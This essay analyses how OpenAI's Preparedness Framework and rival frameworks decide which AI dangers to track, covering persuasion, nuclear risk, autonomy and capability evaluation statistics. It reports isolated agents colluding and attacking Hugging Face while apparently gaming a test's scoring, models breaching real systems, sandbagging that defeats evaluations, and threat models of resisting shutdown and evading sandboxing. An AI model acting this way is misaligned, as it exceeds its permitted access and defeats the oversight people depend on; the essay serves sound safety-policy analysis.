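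The choice of baseline year can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI sets the High threshold at an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Mowshowitz observes that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to that threshold when it published the framework.

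OpenAI uses a different comparison, marginal risk, to decide how strong its safeguards must be. Marginal risk is the danger that one more model adds when other dangerous models already exist. If a competitor releases a model with a High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, withholding the same capability protects people less. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that the competitor has done this and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

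None of this removes a capability from the list, because OpenAI still uses the 2021 comparison to decide what it tracks. The weakness is in the safeguards. OpenAI promises to be more careful than the other company, but the least careful developer then determines the minimum standard, and anything stricter depends on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

### Instantaneous or irremediable

The last criterion is that people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or that the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. It excludes harms that develop slowly enough for people to notice and correct them.

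Mowshowitz dislikes most of the filter but partly defends this criterion: if people can deal with a harm after it begins, that is a good reason to leave it out. His objection is that some capabilities could weaken the response. A model that was extremely good at persuasion might persuade people that nothing was wrong, including the people responsible for assessing it. The harm would be slow and, on paper, reversible, and nobody would reverse it. Reviewers therefore need to ask whether anyone would still be able and willing to apply a remedy once the harm had begun. (OpenAI's decision on persuasion comes in the next section.)

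OpenAI sometimes chooses to interpret the criterion generously. It describes the risk from AI self-improvement as "potentially" irremediable. The risk is that capabilities advance too fast for people to keep track of them, with consequences that OpenAI itself calls hard to predict. Speeding up research doesn't kill anyone directly, so a strict reviewer could have asked for the rest of the causal pathway and rejected the candidate when nobody could supply it. I think OpenAI was right to include it, but an equally generous interpretation would admit several capabilities that OpenAI left out.

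### Two candidates, tested against all five

The table applies the criteria to two candidates. The first, helping novices make a known biological weapon, is one of OpenAI's High thresholds. The second is designing molecular manufacturing, which would build objects with machines that put individual molecules in place. This second candidate is the author's illustration, and neither the example nor the answers come from OpenAI. No known law of nature rules out molecular manufacturing, and living cells assemble proteins in a similar way, but nobody knows how to develop that process into a general-purpose machine.

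| Criterion | Helping novices make a known biological weapon | Designing molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: experts can describe the steps | In outline only: nobody can describe the middle steps |
| Measurable | Yes, though different tests give different pictures | No: nobody knows what a correct design looks like |
| Severe | Yes | Possibly, but the threat model would be guesswork |
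| Net new | Yes: novices could not do it with 2021 tools | Yes: nobody can do it at all |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes for an agent that spreads faster than people can contain it | Unknown |

The biological candidate passes because people already understand the work. OpenAI divides it into five stages, from the initial idea to release, and its tests cover the sensitive information needed at each stage, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. They also check whether a model can use outside tools, for example to order materials online. The results may not "closely track" the harm, given the gap described earlier between written protocols and laboratory work. OpenAI partly allows for this by supplementing its automated tests with what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies and expert testing.

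Molecular manufacturing best meets the "net new" criterion, because there is no known method for it. For the same reason, it is less "plausible" and fails the "measurable" criterion. Evaluators could test related skills, such as protein design or the simulation of chemical reactions, but they couldn't tell whether a high score brought a model any closer to a working design. OpenAI's criteria would therefore keep this candidate off the tracked list whether experts thought it quite likely that a model would find a design within five years or put the chance at one in a billion.

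OpenAI treats a comparable unknown in biology differently. Its Critical threshold for biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, though nobody can list the steps in advance. But biology is already a tracked category, with tests, specialists and a lower threshold that a model would probably cross first. An undiscovered danger is therefore much more likely to get attention if it resembles one that developers already track. Molecular manufacturing resembles none of the tracked categories, except perhaps chemistry.

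### Tracked and research categories

A capability that fails one or more criteria can still become a research category. OpenAI uses this category for capabilities that could cause severe harm but need better threat models or tests before anyone can measure them rigorously. It also includes capabilities, such as sandbagging, that do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against the tracked dangers.

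OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, reviews the findings on each research category and considers whether to recommend a change to the framework. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI lists potential responses to findings in its research categories. If testers find that a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI would look for a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. If a model can undermine safeguards and also has a High or Critical capability, OpenAI would require evidence that the safeguards still hold. These responses mostly protect the tracked categories. Because research categories have no thresholds, a developer under commercial pressure would find it easier to postpone work on them.

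Molecular manufacturing could qualify as a research category, because OpenAI requires only that a category have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm and need work now. But the rules don't require OpenAI to consider molecular manufacturing, and the company has set no deadline for promoting or dropping a research category.

Outside opinion on the new structure was mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that several safety and security experts welcomed the clearer categories and greater emphasis on emerging threats, while others objected to the changes. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman calls the structure more sensible than the old one but is moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz regrets the loss of the old Low and Medium levels, which let people discuss how close a model was to danger. OpenAI removed them because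 they had played no part in its operational decisions. Both points have some force, since a Medium rating triggered no action but did record a partial capability.

OpenAI also limits its tests to new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. These include every frontier model it plans to release. A smaller model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

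### How other developers filter

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, partly informed its criteria. Meta looked for outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It had no separate criterion for measurability, but it considered an outcome plausible only if analysts could define a threat scenario they could simulate, which excludes many of the candidates that a measurability criterion would.

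Meta's 2026 framework gives more weight than OpenAI's rules do to dangers that Meta can't measure. Meta names some outcomes that it is investigating without rigorous tests, and a new risk of unknown likelihood can contribute to its highest rating. Under OpenAI's rules, the same uncertainty could keep a capability off the tracked list.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses critical capability levels, which mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company sets these levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. "Foreseeable" raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's "plausible", because it depends on what the analysts can foresee. "Main" may also lead analysts to consider probability, since they could easily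 treat an improbable path as a minor one.

Anthropic relies more on written argument. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, it publishes risk reports in which it describes the risks from its models and defends how it manages them. These reports can cover dangers that have no good test, but they can also omit a danger, which readers may find harder to notice than a missing entry in a fixed list.

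| Framework | How a danger gets on the list | Levels of capability or risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | It meets five criteria; some that fail become research categories | High and Critical |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | It fits the definitions in California and EU rules | Three tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control |
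| Meta | It is a catastrophic outcome with a threat scenario to which AI would contribute substantially | Ratings, of which "critical" is the highest |
| Google DeepMind | It lies on a main foreseeable path to severe harm | Critical capability levels |
| Anthropic | Anthropic identifies it as a serious threat and analyses it | Separate thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons |

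All four companies therefore grade how dangerous a listed capability has become, but the decision to list it is closer to yes-or-no. The clearest exceptions are OpenAI's research categories and the outcomes Meta is still investigating. These exceptions matter most for improbable capabilities, which might justify a few weeks of an analyst's time but not a laboratory trial.

### The objection that the filter covers only named dangers

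Mowshowitz mainly objects that the *Preparedness Framework* applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. He thinks it is hopeless to defend only against moves one can describe in detail, especially when the opponent could be a highly capable AI system. The first version of the framework had a separate category for "unknown unknowns". Under the second, OpenAI revises the list once it learns of a new danger, which he thinks defeats the purpose of the old category.

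He finds the same gap in OpenAI's choice of safeguards. For each tracked capability, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways the harm could occur, then selects safeguards against them. Both steps could miss an unexpected route to a listed harm.

The best reply is that a category has little effect without a test and a threshold. Evaluators cannot measure "unknown unknowns", so they could not show that a model had reached the High level, and any decision to hold it back would rest on a hunch. Named categories let outsiders check whether OpenAI ran the tests it promised. OpenAI can look for unknown dangers by other means, such as open-ended testing and monitoring, and add what it finds to the list.

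This is a good defence of having criteria for tracking, but a weaker one of the whole system, because it assumes that developers search for unlisted dangers, which in 2025 they had barely promised to do. OpenAI also treats uncertainty about listed and unlisted capabilities differently. It has sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold for a listed capability because it couldn't rule that out. But if nobody can describe the pathway or build the test for an unlisted capability, OpenAI counts that uncertainty as a reason to leave it off the list.

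The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports neither side completely. An unreleased OpenAI model attacked the platform during testing in July 2026. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity as a category, so the filter had not excluded the danger. But OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in Constantin's report.

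OpenAI's later measures depend less on naming dangers. Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything concerning. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost, and OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI says it is working on a framework for this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges safeguards by stage, from sandboxed research to internal use and public release.

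Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed industry-wide thresholds for general capability. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The measure of capability would combine perplexity (how well a model predicts text) with other evaluations. At the first threshold, the priority would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

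Such a threshold could require precautions against a capability that nobody has thought of, including the design of molecular manufacturing, as long as it arrived with a general rise in ability. It would not help evaluators decide what to test for. A smaller model trained specifically on biology could also be dangerous despite unremarkable general scores, and probably only a test for that danger would reveal it.

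## What happened to capabilities left off the main lists

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with most of model autonomy, into new research categories.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower in these areas once safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, rates that model Medium for persuasion, for model autonomy, and for the category that included nuclear help, but Low for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity stayed on the list, and about a year and a half later OpenAI rated Astra Critical for it.

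### Persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI rated a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human effort it could replace at almost no cost. A Medium model would be as persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with an ordinary person. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

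Two months before the change, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the coming revision would refine its risk thresholds, mitigation strategies and more. In April, it wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which of the five criteria they failed to meet, but in the same sentence it cited its definition of severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

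OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws on labelling the origin of digital content. It promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are. It said it would deal with misuse by banning the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and applying its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios for *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

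That is partly right, but a ban on political use doesn't reveal how persuasive a model is, and investigators can find misuse only after it has begun. The Model Spec governs what a model does by default, not what it can do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect it.

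*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the decision. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said it ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake, given that models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems came close to posing them. The o3-mini rating partly supports her concern, though the timing doesn't prove a motive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that its harm is vaguer than that of a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

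Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had not even become a research category. He asked OpenAI's own o3 model to assess the company's argument and got the answer that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should be restored at least to research status. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but Mowshowitz's objection is strong, because a research category needs only the potential to contribute to severe harm and commits OpenAI to no thresholds.

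Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice also lists manipulation, so OpenAI included it again in May 2026, in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three areas in that framework but not for manipulation, and suggests that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

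A month later, researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere released a preprint that tested persuasion directly, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

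To encourage the human experts to try hard, the researchers awarded prizes of £250 to £1,000 to the four best performers in each expert group and let the debaters choose the issues. The table shows how many points each expert group moved opinion compared with the control conversation, and how many points further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
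| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

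The AI models' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the volume of information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, conversations with more claims were also more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

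In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised the average donation about 7p above the control group's. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21p.

Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

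These results alone do not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because a change of opinion about a UK policy is neither a death nor a financial loss. Someone still has to explain how such a change could lead to either.

One possible pathway is to swing an election. To overturn a one-point lead, a campaign must switch just over half a percent of voters. Suppose one conversation in twenty switches a vote. (This figure is invented, because the experiments measured opinions on policies, not votes.) The campaign would then need conversations with about a tenth of all voters. AI makes the conversations cheap, but few people will discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes unless someone pays them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that in mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than the strength of the message.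 It matters less here that the effect fades, because it has to last only until polling day. But even a swung election would not count as severe under OpenAI's definition unless it led to deaths or financial losses on the required scale.

Fraud is a more direct pathway, because its losses are already measured in money. An AI model that outperforms professional fundraisers may also be good at running scams. The donation experiment is only indirect evidence of this, since people gave away part of a small bonus, not their savings. The losses would also reach OpenAI's threshold only if OpenAI added together a great many separate frauds.

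The results would have been harder to set aside under the 2023 levels, because OpenAI had defined Medium by the persuasiveness of ordinary people and these AI models beat champion debaters. Whether they reach High is debatable, because the experiments did not test the effect of the reputation and audience that a national leader or campaigner also has. OpenAI would still have had to decide which level a comparable model reached before releasing it, but it no longer has a persuasion threshold to apply.

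The argument that nobody can test persuasion before release is also weaker now. Hackenburg and colleagues got clear results with ordinary online participants, and a developer could run a smaller version of their study on an unreleased model. But OpenAI's measurability criterion requires tests that closely track severe harm, and nobody has yet shown that shifts on an opinion scale track it.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

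OpenAI gave two reasons for moving nuclear and radiological help to a research category. The first is that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, although basic design information is public, so nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. The second is that a builder needs specialised equipment and fissile material (the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), which an AI model can't supply.

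Secrecy makes nuclear capabilities hard to measure. A company without access to classified information may be unable to write a good test or tell whether a model's answer is correct. The physical barriers, by contrast, are a reason to expect an attempt to fail, though a weaker reason when a government already has nuclear facilities. OpenAI's definition of the category includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", which fits a state's secret programme at least as well as a terrorist plot.

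Both reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't require fissile material or a working bomb design. OpenAI calls nuclear and radiological risks "related but distinct" and gives priority to nuclear research because it expects nuclear weapons to do far more damage. It does not give a separate reason for leaving radiological weapons off the tracked list.

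OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and it tests how well they refuse. It also committed to consulting the US government on how to assess nuclear risks. But a refusal test measures a tendency rather than a capability, so it doesn't show how much the model could help a user who got around the refusals.

OpenAI's published position has changed little since then. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI repeats the 2025 reasons almost word for word and says it will continue to develop threat models. The framework has a single set of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. A model could therefore become much more useful to a nuclear weapons programme without meeting the description of a higher tier.

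In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been assessing its models for nuclear proliferation risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Together they had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. This kind of partnership may offer a way around the secrecy problem, since a government agency can judge answers that a company cannot. But the detailed results will probably stay secret too, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap such work has closed.

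### Autonomy and the Hugging Face break-in

The 2023 category of model autonomy covered several abilities: completing long chains of tasks, acquiring resources, surviving and replicating outside a developer's control, and doing AI research. OpenAI split it up in 2025. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, while two other parts became research categories:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, without human direction, that is enough to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack.
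- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together add up to severe harm.

OpenAI explained that the threat models for these two were "not yet sufficiently mature" for tracking. It thought they deserved more research and might qualify later.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

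The event closely resembles long-range autonomy as OpenAI had defined it. In 2025, OpenAI had described a similar danger under its cybersecurity category, warning that a model with both cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxing (confinement to a closed computing environment) or monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to control every other risk. It therefore had at least an outline of the threat model that it called immature. The break-in was also not a complete anomaly, since Anthropic then reported finding evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

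This doesn't show that the research label caused the break-in. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity and still underestimated the model's abilities, so tracking autonomy too might not have corrected that mistake. The model was also still being tested, and OpenAI requires most of its High-level safeguards only before release or large-scale internal use. Even with the research label, the framework includes a planned response to long-range autonomy. If the model also has a High or Critical capability in a tracked category, that response is a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

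A tracked category for autonomy could still have helped, because OpenAI would have needed a threshold and a test for it. The people running that test might have noticed how long the agents could work, and how readily they worked together, before anyone gave them a hacking task. This is speculation, and it assumes OpenAI would have run the test early enough.

The break-in is much weaker evidence about autonomous replication. The published accounts describe an attack on another company, not a model that copied itself, earned money or resisted shutdown. OpenAI has also defined this category so narrowly that the break-in could hardly count, because the severe harm must occur without capabilities from any tracked category, and hacking is one of them. A model that escaped by hacking and then paid for its servers with stolen money would probably fall under cybersecurity instead. This definition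 avoids counting the same danger twice, but makes it hard for any realistic incident to show that replication deserves its own category.

OpenAI responded mainly with containment. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing. These controls limit the damage from an autonomous model even if no one has measured its autonomy. They also cost money and slow research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so a developer needs a way to decide which models require them.

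OpenAI's framework for regulators, written two months before the break-in, includes levels for loss of control. At the highest level, a model can acquire resources despite active resistance and carry out detailed plans while avoiding detection. But OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

### Whether judgements of likelihood lay behind the stated reasons

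OpenAI excluded persuasion by definition, nuclear help largely because it was hard to measure, and autonomy because the threat models were immature. It did not give low probability as its formal reason in any of these cases. Taken literally, each of the reasons it gave could exclude a harm that was almost certain to happen.

Likelihood probably still played some part. This is clearest in the nuclear decision, because physical barriers matter only if they make success less likely. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2023, when it singled out biological and chemical threats because their material requirements were less demanding.

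OpenAI can hardly have thought persuasive models improbable, since its own had already reached Medium for persuasion. It may have doubted that such models would lead to thousands of deaths. Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues can do little to settle that doubt, because it concerns the consequences of the capability.

The autonomy decision is harder to interpret. The threat model may have been immature simply because nobody had worked out the steps. But analysts also tend to spend less time on dangers that seem far off, so a threat model can stay immature because people think the threat is unlikely. OpenAI gave some reason to suspect this when it tracked AI self-improvement despite finding its consequences hard to predict. It wrote in the same framework that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", so it may have expected models to speed up research well before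 they could act alone for long periods. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published such a forecast.

If that was the reasoning, autonomy was the worst of the three to demote, because the doubt was about what models could do, and a capability test can resolve that. Much of the doubt about nuclear weapons and persuasion concerns materials, attackers and voters, and even an excellent test of the model would leave most of it unresolved.

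## How evaluators judge whether a capability is likely

Evaluators can use failed tests, trends in simpler abilities, and expert forecasts to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability or will soon have it. Failed tests and trends help them judge only whether a capability is "unlikely" in the sense that models lack it. Forecasters can also estimate whether anyone would attempt the harm and succeed.

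### What a run of failures can rule out

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, its true success rate may still be well above zero. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts on average, for example, has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. Evaluators therefore need to know how high the true rate could be before so many failures would be surprising.

Call the chance of success on each attempt p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is exactly 5%:

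(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten failures give a bound of about 26%, and a hundred give about 3%. It takes 299 failures in a row to bring the bound below 1%.

The 5% is not the probability that the true rate lies above the bound, because that also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test. An attacker may still succeed even when the bound is low, since a model whose success rate is exactly at the bound has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another n attempts. An evaluator who has seen a model fail ten out of ten times therefore can't rule out that an attacker who also tries ten times will probably succeed.

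The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model never finished, so its true completion rate could have been as high as 26%. More runs would have narrowed the range fairly cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 299 runs would cost about $25,000. Evaluators could afford that for a few decisive tasks, but they could not repeat an eight-week laboratory trial hundreds of times.

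The bound also applies only to the version of the model evaluators tested. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, AISI had access to a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

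### Why a poor test makes the bound too low

The formula gives an upper bound on the success rate only under the conditions of the test. If elicitation was weak, the model's success rate under stronger elicitation can exceed that bound, even though the arithmetic is correct.

A cap on how much text a model may process and produce can limit its performance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, mainly so that AISI could compare results over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and thinks that models would probably do better with more.

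Refusals can also be mistaken for inability. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating those tasks a few times. Counting each refusal as a failed attempt would have underestimated the model's capability.

Repeating the same test may not help if a model underperforms on purpose. Suppose the model would succeed with probability p if it tried, but it tries in only a fraction q of the runs. Its success rate in the test is then q × p, so the evaluator has to divide the upper bound on that rate by q to get a bound on p. A hundred failures limit p to about 3% if the model always tries, to about 30% if it tries in one run out of ten, and not at all if it never tries. The evaluator doesn't know q, and a model that recognises one run as a test will probably recognise the others. Changing the prompts, tools or budget may therefore reveal more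 than running the same test again.

### Trends in simpler abilities

Evaluators can learn more from a failed test if they record how far the model got. The Last Ones, a cyberattack test, divides its attack into 32 steps across about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network but no login details. It must find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and extract sensitive data from a protected database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

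Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. An evaluator who recorded only its ten failures would have learned little, but the step count showed that a model could already get halfway. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI has since published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network.

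| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Finished 0 of 10 runs; 16 steps on average |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 |
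| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 11 runs that were not cut short |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 12 runs |

Modest gains in reliability at each step can take a model from rarely finishing to finishing often. If each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success, s, and any failure ends the run, the chance of finishing is s^32. That is 3% when s is 0.90, 19% when s is 0.95, and 52% when s is 0.98.

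The calculation is only a rough guide because real steps are not equally hard. An average of 16 steps would imply that Opus 4.6 finished about 21% of its runs, but it finished none of ten. An average of 22 steps would imply 46% for Mythos Preview, which finished 30%. With so few runs, chance could explain both gaps, but so could one or two very hard steps late in the attack. An evaluator who relied on the average would miss such hard steps, and might underestimate how much a model would improve once it could get past them.

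AISI's forecasts show how hard it is to extrapolate capability trends. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, time horizons would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not say whether a new, faster trend had begun.

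AISI also began to run out of suitable tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt, even with the token limit. This shows that the model can handle tasks of that length, but not how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed. AISI must build harder tests to measure the next stage of the trend, which takes time.

Zero Energy took five months to build, and its developers predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Mathur reports the full counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and they leave much less doubt than the earlier results with no successes. The same formula works in reverse, so twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest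 a true success rate of at least 78% in that test.

The simulated company in Zero Energy has separate networks for its offices, its administrators and its research staff. AISI told the models to recover a stored form of the research network's administrator password, but gave them no hints and had not planted a route to it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks, so it would have been difficult to predict from the number of steps models completed there.

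The result still doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' security features, and there was no security team to respond to the attack. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Both views can be right, since AISI may have underestimated the models while also giving them an easier target than a real company.

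Trends also help evaluators estimate when a capability will spread. AISI found that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers can monitor the users of their closed models, but nobody can monitor everyone who downloads an open one. An evaluator who considers misuse unlikely because one company controls access should expect that estimate to hold for only a few months. The gap may change, and AISI cautions that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

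GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. This matters for forecasting because better general planning could fix the second problem without any extra training in hacking. A capability with no known route, such as molecular manufacturing, has no agreed steps to count, so this kind of evidence is hardly available.

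### What expert forecasters got wrong

In biology, researchers have compared experts' forecasts with what happened. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

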